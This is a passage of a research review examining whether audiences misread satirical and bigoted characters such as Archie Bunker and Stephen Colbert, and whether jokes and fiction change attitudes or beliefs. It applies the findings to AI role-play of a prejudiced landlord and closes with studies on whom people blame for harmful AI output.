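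John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht thought that Vidmar and Rokeach had measured prejudice poorly and should not have questioned only white viewers. In 1973 they surveyed 118 white and 71 black adults in one Southern city, most of them students or members of clubs and churches. White viewers who were more prejudiced liked Archie better, agreed with him more and were more likely to call his racial views valid. But racial attitudes were not strongly linked to how much people enjoyed the show or how often they watched it. A repeat of the survey in 1975 gave similar results.

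The more prejudiced white viewers were also more likely to think the show harmed race relations. The simplest version of selective perception doesn't easily explain this, since we might expect viewers who thought a popular programme was on their side to defend it. Perhaps some of them realised the show was mocking people like them. Others may have thought somebody was stirring up trouble, like the readers for whom the Mr Biggott cartoons backfired.

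Among black viewers, racial attitudes had no significant relationship with liking Archie or agreeing with him. Those who enjoyed the programme most also disagreed with him most. But black viewers who scored higher on prejudice were more likely to say that they knew a lot of white people like Archie. Similarly, a student who interviews the landlord might not side with him but still decide that everyone in 1962 talked that way.

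In 1976 Johnson, then a master's student in Texas, surveyed students at a private school in Dallas and found almost no relationship between their dogmatism scores and their answers to fourteen questions about the programme. He tested each question on all 90 usable questionnaires, on the 33 Jewish students and on the rest, making 42 comparisons. Only one was significant, on how much students liked Archie's daughter, Gloria, and chance alone would produce about two. Johnson suggested that the programme had lost its power to shock after five years, that his students were unusual, or that the earlier tests had been unreliable. A simpler reason may be that only five of these students thought Archie made more sense than Mike, so there was little sympathy with Archie for dogmatism to explain.

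Their answers are still useful, because they show how badly some questions measure misreading:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who makes more sense? | Mike 84, Archie 5 |
| Does Archie win or lose? | Loses 61, wins 22 |
| Do you like Archie? | Like 41, neither 36, dislike 13 |
| Do you agree with Archie? | Disagree 55, neither 26, agree 7 |
| Whom does the show make the most fun of? | Edith (his wife) 47, Archie 34, Mike 8 |
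| Who is the butt of the most jokes? | Mike 49, Edith 21, Archie 17 |

Nearly all these students sided with Mike, yet more than half said he was the butt of the most jokes. These answers are consistent, because the show favored Mike even though Archie, his father-in-law, insulted him every week. A researcher who asked only about the jokes would have concluded that most of the students had missed the satire. An AI company that wanted to know how users understand a bigoted character would need to ask them directly whether the story, the AI or the company endorses the character's views.

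### Stephen Colbert

LaMarre and colleagues asked more directly whether viewers thought Colbert meant what he said. They showed 332 students at a large Midwestern university a three-minute clip in which Colbert, in character as a conservative pundit, interviewed the liberal broadcaster Amy Goodman. He introduced her as a "super liberal lefty", told her that conservatives were right and liberals wrong, and defended embedding journalists with American troops in Iraq. The students placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, then rated several statements, including one that Colbert pretends to be joking but really means what he says.

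The more conservative students were, the more likely they were to think Colbert meant what he said ($B = .377$, $p < .001$). $B$ is the change in a student's score for each step towards the conservative end of the scale, controlling for age, sex, race, income, party and how often the student watched the show. Conservative students were also more likely to think that Colbert personally disliked liberals ($B = .246$) and that he was socially conservative ($B = .119$). Conservative and liberal students did not differ significantly in how funny they found him ($B = .017$), but LaMarre and colleagues calculated that a study of this size had only a 40% chance of detecting a small effect.

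Ideology had a clear but modest effect, accounting for about 6% of the variation in whether students thought Colbert was sincere. The average answer was close to neutral, so the result does not mean that most conservatives thought he was sincere. Women rated his sincerity 1.6 points higher than men did, slightly more than the predicted gap between a student who chose "liberal" and one who chose "conservative". The theory of selective perception does not predict this difference between men and women. Students who watched the show more often were less likely to think he meant it, which suggests that familiarity with a performer helps viewers recognize satire, or that people who get the joke keep watching.

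In an interview for WNYC Studios, LaMarre said that conservatives in this study understood Colbert's act was satire, and even that he was parodying a conservative, but thought liberals were his real target. She was correcting the presenter, Bob Garfield, who had given the popular version of the study, that most conservatives take Colbert's fake politics at face value. She compared the satire to a hurtful remark followed by a smile and "just kidding", which leaves everyone wondering whether the speaker meant it. LaMarre was perhaps too confident when she said the results left no question about this, because the survey combined recognising satire and thinking Colbert "not serious at all" in one statement. But her reading fits the finding that liberals and conservatives were equally amused.

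Her correction also changes what a company might do about a misread character. Labelling the character as satire would tell these viewers something they already know. They have recognised the act but misjudged the opinion behind it, like a reader who knows the landlord is a character but thinks the novel supports him. Only a cue about what the performer or author believes would address that mistake, and viewers who think the jokes hide a sincere message may not trust it.

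Unlike Jon Stewart, Colbert refused to step out of character, and LaMarre and colleagues attribute the misreading to this. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. None of the students saw a clip of Stewart, and the two men's programmes differed in many other ways. A proper test would have one performer deliver the same jokes with and without stepping out of character.

The study also lacks a comparison with a conservative who satirises liberals. LaMarre told WNYC Studios that she had not found one who did so in the same deadpan way, since audiences already knew where broadcasters such as Rush Limbaugh and Glenn Beck stood. Without that comparison, researchers can't be sure that people misread satire because they sympathise with the character. Conservatives might instead be readier than liberals to take deadpan humour as sincere, whoever is speaking. An AI could provide the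 comparison by playing deadpan bigots or zealots of any political leaning in the same style.

LaMarre and colleagues also examined whether students' misreading of Colbert was linked to their own opinions. They asked students whether they favoured embedding journalists with the troops and whether they thought Colbert did. More conservative students favoured it more ($B = .112$) and were more likely to think that Colbert favoured it ($B = .109$). Students who thought Colbert favoured it tended to favour it themselves ($B = .493$). Controlling for what students thought Colbert believed almost eliminated the link between ideology and their own opinion ($B = .011$), a result known as full mediation. One interpretation is that conservatives misread Colbert and then moved towards the view they thought he held.

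The same numbers would appear if students' own opinions influenced how they perceived Colbert, rather than the reverse. Students who already favoured embedding may have assumed that Colbert agreed with them, just as the students in Ross's signboard study assumed that most people would choose as they had. The students answered both questions in one sitting, so it is impossible to tell from the data which opinion came first. LaMarre and colleagues call the analysis cursory and say they are far from suggesting that perceptions of Colbert drive people's attitudes.

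The figures do not quite fit together, either. In a simple model of this kind, the whole association between ideology and opinion should equal the part that bypasses Colbert plus the part that runs through him, which is the product of the two links on that route:

$$.011 + (.109 \times .493) \approx .065$$

The reported association is .112. Missing answers or different control variables at different steps could explain the gap. If the figures are taken as reported, though, the path through Colbert accounts for about half of the association, which falls short of full mediation.

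### Whether watching changed anyone

LaMarre and colleagues call their work an experiment, but they showed every student the same clip. In an experiment on persuasion, researchers randomly assign what each person sees and then compare the groups. Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris did this in a separate study of Colbert, in which one group watched nothing. Without such a comparison, a survey can show that conservatives and liberals, or more and less prejudiced viewers, read the same character differently, but not that the character changed either group's views.

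Vidmar and Rokeach had the same difficulty with their finding that prejudiced students watched *All in the Family* more often. They thought these students first misread Archie as a man who told the truth, then kept watching because he seemed to support them. But watching could also have made students more prejudiced. Or their parents might have shared Archie's opinions and controlled the television, which would explain both the prejudice and the viewing.

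*Archie Bunker in a Foreign Culture* (1976) followed a national sample of 503 Dutch people through eight broadcasts of the programme. It measured their ethnocentrism, their intolerance of other lifestyles and their authoritarianism as parents, and related these to what they watched, how they understood it and what they remembered. Questioning the same people repeatedly can show whether prejudice comes before heavy viewing or after it, but not what they would have thought if they had never seen the programme.

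This problem would be harder to solve in surveys of people who talk to AI characters. Lear and his writers chose Archie's lines, and every viewer of an episode heard the same ones, but a user chooses the AI character, influences what it says and decides how long to talk to it. If a survey found that people who often talk to bigoted characters are more prejudiced than other users, the characters might have influenced them, or they might have sought out characters who agreed with them.

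## Experiments on whether satire, bigoted jokes and fiction change attitudes

Random assignment avoids this difficulty. The groups should start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from what people saw or read. Political scientists have run such experiments with television satire, and psychologists have run them with sexist jokes and short stories.

The experiments measured different things. After an hour with the landlord, a reader might think worse of the families he turns away, which is a change of attitude. She might think no worse of them but mind less when a real landlord refuses them a flat, which psychologists call tolerance of discrimination. Or she might form a factual belief, such as that these families often fell behind on the rent. Evidence of one change doesn't establish the others. A man who acts on a prejudice after hearing a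 joke may have held it for years, so his action doesn't show that the joke changed his attitude.

### Satire

Baumgartner and Morris published their experiment on Colbert in 2008. According to The New Republic, they recruited more than 800 students, mostly from introductory politics courses, and divided them into three groups. One group watched clips of Colbert, another watched clips on the same topics from *The O'Reilly Factor*, a sincere conservative talk show, and the third watched nothing. The topics included American policy on torture and the scandal around the Republican congressman Mark Foley.

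Students who watched a liberal comedian's parody of a conservative and students who watched a real conservative both ended up more sympathetic to conservative positions. They were more likely to think that Republicans would manage the economy better than Democrats, and they felt warmer towards President George W. Bush. The experiment measured political attitudes and did not concern prejudice against a group.

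Morris attributes the shift to misunderstanding, since early in Colbert's career "people didn't know where he was coming from". But students who understood him might have shifted too, because Colbert had to make conservative arguments in order to parody them. Students who knew he was joking still heard those arguments, as O'Reilly's viewers did. If hearing them was enough to cause the shift, a clearer signal that Colbert was joking would not have prevented it. The three groups' average scores can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to ask each viewer what they thought Colbert believed, then check whether the viewers who thought he was sincere were the ones who shifted.

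*Climate as Comedy* (Brewer and McKnight, 2015), an experiment with 424 people, tested whether satirical coverage of climate change affected viewers' certainty that global warming is happening, and whether viewers' politics predicted how they interpreted the message. Its main outcome was certainty about a fact, though, and a viewer can accept that the planet is warming without feeling any differently about a party or a president.

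Colbert's viewers in the 2008 experiment also became less confident that they understood politics. Similar research on Jon Stewart, who makes it clear when he is joking, found that his viewers became more confident. That fits Morris's explanation, because people who can't tell what a speaker means may well conclude that the subject is too hard for them. Baumgartner and Morris (2011) stressed that late-night comedy programmes do not all affect their viewers in the same way.

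The students answered the questions straight after the clips, so the shift may have been brief. They were all under 25, and 81% were white. Colbert's programme had also begun only in 2005, and audiences learned what to expect from his character over the following years. An operator's newly invented character has no such reputation, so in that respect it is more like Colbert's character in the programme's early days.

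### Opposite effects that cancel

An average can also hide changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people read the landlord's speech and then rate their agreement with him from 0 to 100. Eighty of them find him repellent and move 2 points away from his view. The other twenty find him persuasive and move 8 points towards it. The average change is

$$(0.8 \times -2) + (0.2 \times 8) = -1.6 + 1.6 = 0$$

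A researcher who compares these readers with a group who never saw the speech will find no difference on average, even though every reader changed. The result would also reassure a company that should worry about the twenty.

The best remedy is to measure people's sympathies before they read the speech and to analyse people with different sympathies separately. Researchers could instead check whether readers' scores are more spread out than everyone else's, but this takes a very large experiment. If scores normally have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and the changes are unrelated to people's starting scores, the speech would raise the standard deviation to only about 10.8. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 1,400 people in each group.

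Anyone disappointed by a null result can suggest that two hidden groups moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. Chance alone will usually produce some subgroup that appears to have moved. The argument deserves weight when the researchers named the groups in advance and had a reason to expect them to differ.

### Jokes that make prejudice seem permitted

The psychologist Thomas Ford studies what he calls disparagement humour, which amuses people by belittling a social group. *Psychology behind the unfunny consequences of jokes that denigrate* (Ford, 2016) gives the example of a joke that NASA has never sent a woman to the moon because the moon doesn't need cleaning yet. The joke combines an insult with a signal that nobody should take it seriously.

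Ford and Mark Ferguson set out their *prejudiced norm theory* in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004). It starts from the observation that prejudiced people usually hide their views for fear of criticism and look for signs of what the people around them will accept. A disparaging joke puts listeners in a playful mood in which they are less critical. If they go along with it, they take it as a sign that discrimination against the group is tolerable for now. People with little prejudice have no use for this permission, but highly prejudiced people may act on views they already held. The theory therefore predicts that disparaging jokes increase discrimination without changing attitudes.

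Ford and three graduate students tested this in two experiments published in 2008 (summary reprinted in Discover's *NCBI ROFL*). They first measured men's *hostile sexism*, or antagonism towards women. In one experiment, participants read sexist jokes, sexist statements that were not jokes, or harmless jokes, and then said how much they were willing to donate to a women's organisation. Hostile sexism predicted the size of the donation only after the sexist jokes. In the other experiment, men watched comedy sketches and then divided budget cuts among student organisations. Hostile sexism predicted heavier cuts for a women's organisation only after sexist sketches, and the men's beliefs about whether their peers would approve of the cuts helped to explain the link. In Newswise's *Sexist humor no laughing matter, researcher says*, Ford calls sexist humour a "releaser" of prejudice.

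These results show that sexism and low offers were more closely linked after the sexist jokes, which could have happened in more than one way. Sexist men may have offered less, or the other men may have offered more because the jokes annoyed them. Ford's account implies the former. He writes in The Conversation that in other studies, men high in hostile sexism became more tolerant of gender harassment after sexist jokes. *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism* (Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues, 2013) found that such men also expressed more support for the existing arrangement between the sexes after sexist humour. That outcome is closer to an attitude, but these men too may have been voicing an opinion they already had.

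If the theory is right, the novelist's landlord should do little harm of this kind, because he is courteous and humourless, and sexist statements that were not jokes had no such effect in the donation experiment. A wisecracking bigot in a companion app fits the theory much better, but it is less clear whose tolerance his jokes would signal. The men who cut the budgets were thinking about their fellow students, but someone alone with a chatbot has no fellow listeners to judge by. The user might take the AI's readiness to tell the joke as a sign that the company or people in general find it acceptable, but this is a guess.

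Some experiments extended the theory, suggesting that sexist jokes make men high in hostile sexism report a greater willingness to rape. When other researchers repeated the work, none of their analyses supported this result. Pooling the old and new data gave a Bayes factor of 0.04, meaning that the data were about 25 times more likely if the jokes have no such effect than if they do. The 2008 experiments measured different outcomes, donations and budget cuts, so their results could still be sound. But an effect confined to one part of the sample takes many more participants to establish than an effect on everybody, and the failed replication is a reason to repeat the 2008 experiments too.

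Jokes can also make fun of bigots. Ford and his colleagues compared jokes about Muslims with jokes about racists, and found that only the jokes about Muslims fostered discrimination against their targets. The theory's explanation is that people who dislike racists already say so freely and don't need a joke to make it acceptable. However, the comparison was about how people treat racists. It did not test whether laughing at a racist makes anybody less racist, which is what mattered to the committee behind Mr Biggott.

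Coolidge, in *Subversive or sexist*, studied how people take jokes meant to challenge sexism. He played 238 people recordings of jokes, some disparaging and some meant to be subversive, and altered the voice so that the same joke seemed to come from a man or a woman. Listeners high in hostile sexism tended to enjoy the disparaging humour more. Coolidge measured reactions to the jokes but not attitudes to women afterwards. So these experiments give better evidence that contemptuous jokes can release prejudice than that mocking prejudice reduces it.

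### Messages that people dismiss at first

Someone who decides that a comedian is only joking has little reason to argue with him. In 2007, Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne examined this by giving 212 undergraduates one of four monologues by the American political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier liked Maher more, paid closer attention and thought of fewer counterarguments. They also more readily dismissed the message as a joke that should not affect their opinion. These are associations, and students who already liked Maher may simply have found him funnier.

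In a second study, the researchers wrote more and less funny versions of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy, and attributed it to Rock for only some of the 204 students. Students discounted the funny versions more than the serious ones, although they thought about both to a similar depth. The funny versions were no more persuasive at first, but they had gained influence a week later.

Psychologists call such a gain a *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people remember what somebody said for longer than they remember why they dismissed it. A reader who dismisses the landlord's argument about property rights because he is only a character might remember the argument a week later but forget the reason for dismissing it. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that influence grew more when people learned the reason for discounting a message after the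 message instead of before it. An AI that adds a disclaimer after the landlord speaks would be using the riskier order.

A comedian like Chris Rock often has a serious point when he jokes about a public issue, and his audience knows it. A listener who later stops discounting the message as a joke may only be recovering what the comedian meant. What the landlord says need not be anyone's real view, so readers have a better reason to dismiss it, and perhaps one they are more likely to remember.

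### False facts in stories

Readers can pick up a character's mistakes even when they know the story is fiction. Several experiments on this use *The Kidnapping*, a story about a student's staged abduction. Its characters make claims about the real world, some of them false, such as that mental illness is contagious or that brushing your teeth is bad for them. Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis reported in 1997 that students became more inclined to accept the false claims, though less so when the story was set at their own university. Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock repeated the research in *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999). They consistently found that readers accepted more of what the characters said in conversation, but could not reproduce the weaker effect for stories set at the readers' own university.

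Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, tested knowledge instead of agreement. Students read short stories, then took a general knowledge quiz and used facts from the stories in their answers, including wrong ones. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading a false statement also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when hardly anyone who hadn't read the story gave that answer. By analogy, a reader might remember the landlord's claim about unpaid rent and also feel that she had heard it before, which would make it seem more credible.

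In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the errors just as heavily. Making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention for spotting mistakes, did not help either. Students repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still repeated some. Readers can evidently check a story for accuracy, but seldom do so unless something keeps reminding them.

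Other psychologists changed the narrator. In some versions she was careful and had an excellent memory, and in others she was careless and forgetful. The table gives how often students went along with a false statement from the story:

| Test | Reliable narrator | Unreliable narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, after two stories | 41% | 32% |
| Open questions, after one story that stressed the narrator's expertise | 53% | 39% |
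| Quick true-or-false judgements | 71% | 58% |

Students took a little less from an unreliable narrator, but she still passed on roughly three quarters to four fifths as many errors as a reliable one. In the first of these tests, students gave the same wrong answers only about 5% of the time when the story left the fact out. (The true-or-false figures look high partly because students accepted 42% of false statements that had not come up in the story at all.)

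Users may not apply even this modest scepticism to the landlord. Appel and Mara (2013) distinguish a character's expertise (his ability to get things right) from his trustworthiness (whether the audience thinks he believes what he says). A landlord who keeps his own rent book seems to have expertise, and he is plainly sincere. His prejudice is a good reason to doubt his figures, but it differs from forgetfulness, and these experiments did not test it.

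Readers may also resist the landlord's claims more. Most of the false facts in these stories were incidental, such as which ocean is the largest, and students had no stake in them. The landlord uses his claims to justify what he is doing, so readers have a motive to question them if they object to him and to believe them if they agree with him. Experiments on neutral facts cannot show how much either motive matters.

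### Whether the influence grows

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, used *The Kidnapping* to test for a sleeper effect, in which persuasion grows over time. They moved the story to Heidelberg, added a romance, and wrote two versions, each with eight true and eight false statements. Each statement that was true in one version was false in the other. Of their 81 participants in Cologne, 58 read one of the versions and 23 read an unrelated story. Half answered questions about the facts immediately, and the other half about two weeks later.

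The table shows how much more or less readers agreed with the truth, on a nine-point scale, than people who had read the unrelated story. A minus sign means that readers moved towards the false version.

| Statement in the story | Asked immediately | Asked two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| False | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| True | 0.00 | +0.15 |

False statements clearly influenced readers at both times. People who enjoy thinking hard were no less influenced than anyone else. Appel and Richter concluded that the influence had grown, and suggested that readers had forgotten the information came from a story.

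The evidence for growth is weaker than the paper's title implies. Appel and Richter found that the gap between true and false statements widened from 0.34 to 0.76, but part of that widening came from the true statements. For the false statements alone, the change was 0.27, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 0.18, calculated from the reported figures. The change is therefore one and a half standard errors, and researchers normally look for about two. Different people answered at the two times, which adds noise. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they could not confirm that readers had treated the fictional source as a reason to discount the facts. They suggest reminding people of the source when asking the questions, which should remove the effect if forgetting is the cause.

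*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 14 studies comparing the effects of a story and a non-story message, such as a brochure, both immediately and later. Stories were slightly more persuasive at first, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their advantage was about the same later, at 0.16. They had more effect on attitudes and intentions at both times, but no reliable advantage in changing factual beliefs at either time. Nearly all the studies were about health, so they tested well-meant advice, not bigotry.

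Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage of stories lasts without growing, but their figures are also consistent with it shrinking. Across delays of one day to six months, they found that the advantage fell by 0.002 for each extra day. They describe this decline as close to zero, though over two months it adds up to 0.12, most of the original advantage.

This does not refute Appel and Richter, who compared a story containing false facts with one that left the facts out. Oschatz and Marker compared two ways of delivering a message, such as a story and a brochure, and the gap between them can stay the same while the influence of both rises or falls. Together, the two papers support the view that a story can leave false beliefs that last at least two weeks, but they do not establish that such beliefs usually get stronger.

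People usually keep fiction and fact apart. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) proposes that they do this by reasoning about the content, remembering its source, and linking the information in memory to the idea of fiction. Role-play with an AI could weaken memory of the source, because the landlord's lines appear in the same window as the AI's ordinary answers. If the novelist later remembers only that she read something about unpaid rent there, she may think it came from one of those ordinary answers.

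## Experiments on whether people credit speakers, actors and machines with the views they voice

If the novelist remembers that it was the landlord who complained about unpaid rent, she still has to decide whether the AI agrees with him. Psychologists have studied judgements like this since the 1960s. They show people a speech, explain why the speaker took that side, and ask what the speaker really believes. The speakers have usually been students, though one experiment used a robot, and other researchers have studied how people judge actors. Researchers studying AI output have mostly asked who deserves the blame for it rather than who believes it.

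### Students who argued an assigned side

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay that either defended or criticised Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. Some participants saw an exam question that let the writer pick a side, while others saw one that assigned the side the essay took. They then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The participants' own attitudes averaged about 32.

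When the writers had chosen which side to argue, participants rated the defender of Castro at 59.6 and the critic at 17.4, with higher scores meaning a more pro-Castro attitude. When the exam question had dictated the side, the ratings were 44.1 and 22.9. Participants made some allowance for the instruction, but still thought the two students held clearly different opinions.

Jones and Harris wondered whether some participants had overlooked the exam question or disbelieved it, so they tried again with a draft for a college debate, where people often argue against their own views. For a third experiment they recorded speeches for and against racial segregation by a student from either New Jersey or Georgia. Participants heard the experimenter offer the speaker a list of ready-made arguments and, in some versions, tell him which side to take. The last column of the table, calculated from the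 reported averages, shows how much of the gap between the two sides remained when somebody else had chosen the side. (On the segregation scale, which runs from 15 to 105, high scores mean opposition to segregation.)

| Speech | Free choice: for / against | Assigned: for / against | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essay on Castro | 59.6 / 17.4 | 44.1 / 22.9 | 50% |
| Debate draft on Castro | 57.7 / 22.9 | 41.3 / 23.7 | 51% |
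| Segregation, Northern speaker | 37.7 / 90.1 | 59.7 / 89.5 | 57% |
| Segregation, Southern speaker | 28.9 / 80.8 | 47.9 / 73.2 | 49% |

The instruction removed only about half of the gap each time, although participants understood it. Those who read the assigned defence of Castro in the debate experiment rated the writer's freedom at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also had some participants write an assigned essay first, so that they knew how it felt, but this made no difference to their estimates.

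Of the three, the segregation speeches are the most similar to the landlord's. Participants thought a Northerner who had defended segregation because he was told to was also more conservative on matters he never mentioned, such as trade unions and the powers of the federal government. A reader who credits the AI with the landlord's opinion of his tenants may therefore expect it to share his other political views.

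Jones and Harris suspected that participants were influenced by the freedom the writers still had. The instructor chose the side, but the student had to find and assemble the arguments, and a student who does this well might seem to half believe them. Similarly, the novelist's request fixed the landlord's opinion, but the model came up with his four reasons. Those reasons are poor evidence of conviction, though a reader might take them as a sign of it, because a language model can argue fluently for almost anything, which a student perhaps can't do.

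Participants' own opinions seem to have mattered most when the cues conflicted. Among those who read an assigned defence of Castro, the ones more favourable to him tended to think the writer was too. The correlation was 0.50 in the exam experiment, 0.93 in the debate experiment, and 0.60 for the Northerner who defended segregation on instructions. This fits selective perception, but the groups had between seven and eleven members, and the first correlation was not statistically significant. Jones and Harris also asked for participants' own opinions after the speech, and the speech might have changed those opinions.

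Some participants in the debate experiment read a half-hearted draft that argued both for and against Castro. Those who believed the writer had been told to defend Castro rated his attitude at 33, close to the average student's own position. Those who believed he had chosen freely rated it at about 41, as favourable to Castro as the rating for a writer who had produced a full defence on orders. The groups had only seven and fourteen people, so the difference could be chance. It is still worth testing with AI, because models sometimes hold back when they play a harsh character. A reader who knows what the novelist asked for might take a toned-down landlord as a sign that the AI disapproves of him. A reader who doesn't know would see only a mild bigot, and might suspect the AI as much as if the character had been harsher.

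### Actors and their roles

An actor has less freedom than these students, because a script fixes the words as well as the opinion. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2014) describes two studies that Tal-Or and Papirman published in 2007. Participants read some accurate facts about an actor, then watched him for ten minutes as either a kind, sympathetic man or a ruthless, brutal one. Those who had seen the kind role rated the actor himself higher on good qualities. The results cast doubt on Jones and Harris's expectation that people would learn almost nothing about a speaker who merely read out a speech under strong pressure.

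In the second study, people who felt more absorbed in the story were more inclined to judge the actor by his role. Some participants saw him play both men, one after the other. This did not reduce the error, though it should have made it obvious that he was acting, and the role they saw last influenced them more. A user who has watched an AI play a saint before it plays the landlord may be just as likely to make the same error, and the novelist's absorption in her scene could make her more prone to it.

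However, these participants rated an actor's personality, which is hard to separate from the face and voice he has just used to play somebody brutal. His opinions are probably easier to separate from the role, since few people who watch an actor play a Nazi conclude that he is one.

A role can also affect how people respond when the actor next speaks as himself. Tukachinsky (2019), in *Playing a bad character but endorsing a good cause*, showed people an actor playing either a hero or a villain, and then in a public service announcement. Those who had seen him play the villain thought less well of him and had more negative thoughts about the announcement. If the same happens with AI, users could be less receptive than usual to anything it tells them straight after the landlord's speech, including that it disagrees with him.

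### A robot with an assigned opinion

*Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* compared people's responses to a robot and a human speaker. The researchers recruited American adults online and analysed the answers of 231 of them. Each participant watched a one-minute video of either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, giving a speech for or against legalising medical marijuana. Both speakers gave the same speeches at the same speed with similar gestures. About nine in ten Americans favoured legalisation, so the speech against it expressed the unpopular view.

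The researchers told participants that the speaker had written the speech and had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Participants then rated what the speaker "truly believes" on a scale from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

| Speaker and position | After the popular speech | After the unpopular speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Human, assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
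| Robot, chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot, assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

Across both versions, participants rated the human's belief at 5.52 after the popular speech and 3.89 after the unpopular one, and the robot's at 5.78 and 2.56. The side taken in the speech explained 23% of the variation in the beliefs participants attributed to the human and 58% of the variation in those they attributed to the robot. Participants were also more confident about the robot's beliefs (4.95 out of 7) than about the human's (4.42).

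Telling participants that somebody had assigned the position did not significantly weaken the inference. With both speakers combined, the gap between the two sides shrank from 2.66 points to 2.41 when the position was assigned. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect like the one Jones and Harris found. A rough calculation from the reported spread of answers puts the standard error of the change at about 0.4 points, so the experiment would probably have detected a halving of the gap. The gap shrank more for the human than for the robot, but the study did not report a test of that difference.

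The assignment apparently affected how participants felt about the robot but not what they thought it believed. They rated it 4.71 out of 7 for likeability and similar qualities when it had been told to argue the unpopular side, and 3.90 when it had supposedly chosen that side. Their ratings of the human showed no such difference.

The researchers suggest that this may not be a mistake. People know that a human can say one thing and think another. But a robot does what it is programmed to do, and people may not imagine anything behind the programming that could disagree. An assigned position would then be the robot's attitude, as far as it has one. The researchers suggest that we may be "social psychologists" when we interpret other people and "behaviorists" when we interpret robots, defining a robot's attitude purely by its behavior.

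This would explain why participants were so confident about the robot, but the study did not ask them what they meant by its beliefs. A follow-up could ask what the robot would say about marijuana if nobody gave it a side. Participants who equate its attitude with its instructions should say that depends on its next instructions, while those who credit it with an opinion should expect it to argue against legalisation again. The same question would show whether it matters when a reader says the AI "believes" what the landlord says. He may mean only that someone set it up to say so, and then he has understood the situation. But he has misunderstood it if he expects the AI to disparage the same families when a real landlord asks for help choosing a tenant.

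The difference between robot and human may also have a simpler explanation. Most Americans favoured legalisation, so participants had good reason to guess that a human speaker did too, even when arguing against it. That guess would raise their estimates, and their estimate for the human instructed to argue against legalisation was 4.00, the exact middle of the scale. They had no similar basis for guessing a robot's view, so the speech was their only evidence. People who use chatbots every day do have some idea of what a chatbot normally says about prejudice. If this explanation is right, they should be slower to credit it with the landlord's view than these participants were to credit Pepper with the view it voiced.

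Participants watched a video of Pepper reciting a script on a single topic and could not ask it anything. Pepper argued against legalisation as itself, whereas the landlord is a fictional character who talks about his building and his late wife, which ought to remind readers that he is somebody else. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the problem for readers who can tell that he is a character. It is a better guide to how the friend would react, since the friend may see only an AI giving reasons to turn tenants away.

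The researchers also excluded anyone who opposed legalisation, so every participant who heard the unpopular speech disagreed with it. The results are therefore relevant to readers who dislike the landlord's opinion, but they can't show whether people who share his opinion are more likely or less likely to attribute it to a machine.

### Blame for what an AI produces

People can blame an AI for a bigoted speech without thinking it believes what it said, just as they can blame a newspaper for printing a hateful advertisement. Studies of blame therefore show whom people hold responsible for bad output, but are only weak evidence of whose opinion people think it expresses.

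Many people blame the AI itself when it does something wrong. In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018), participants read about real incidents in which an AI had done something morally wrong. Reading about them led participants to attribute more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, the programmers or the users. Information about the algorithm marginally increased how much of a mind they thought the AI had, so a technical explanation may not stop people from treating it as an agent.

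In a study by Minjoo Joo, reported in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who thought an AI had a more human-like mind blamed it more and tended to blame the company less. An AI playing a courteous landlord with a late wife and a rent book might seem to have more of a mind than one answering in its usual voice. If readers transfer that impression to the AI itself, the company could receive less blame for a character it helped to create.

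People disagree about whether a machine can deserve blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that their view on this was the most important factor in whether and how much they blamed an AI. Those who thought it could deserve blame held the AI about as blameworthy as its developer and its user.

People also disagree about who is to blame when a chatbot manipulates its users. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) notes that people overwhelmingly blame the company or its designers when an ordinary website tricks them. But when the researchers presented a language model that concealed how it reached its answers, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Participants were more likely to blame the model or the user when they had not noticed the manipulation or had come to see it as normal.

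Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied whom people blame when they can't blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business files, and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without the AI.

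One participant in the manuscript case first gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The second time, with the AI no longer in the case, this participant gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company only 30%, less than before. In 73% of the answers that had originally blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some of this shift was unavoidable because the remaining shares had to add up to 100%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this by scaling up everyone's original share in proportion, the victim or user still took on extra blame in 27% of the answers.

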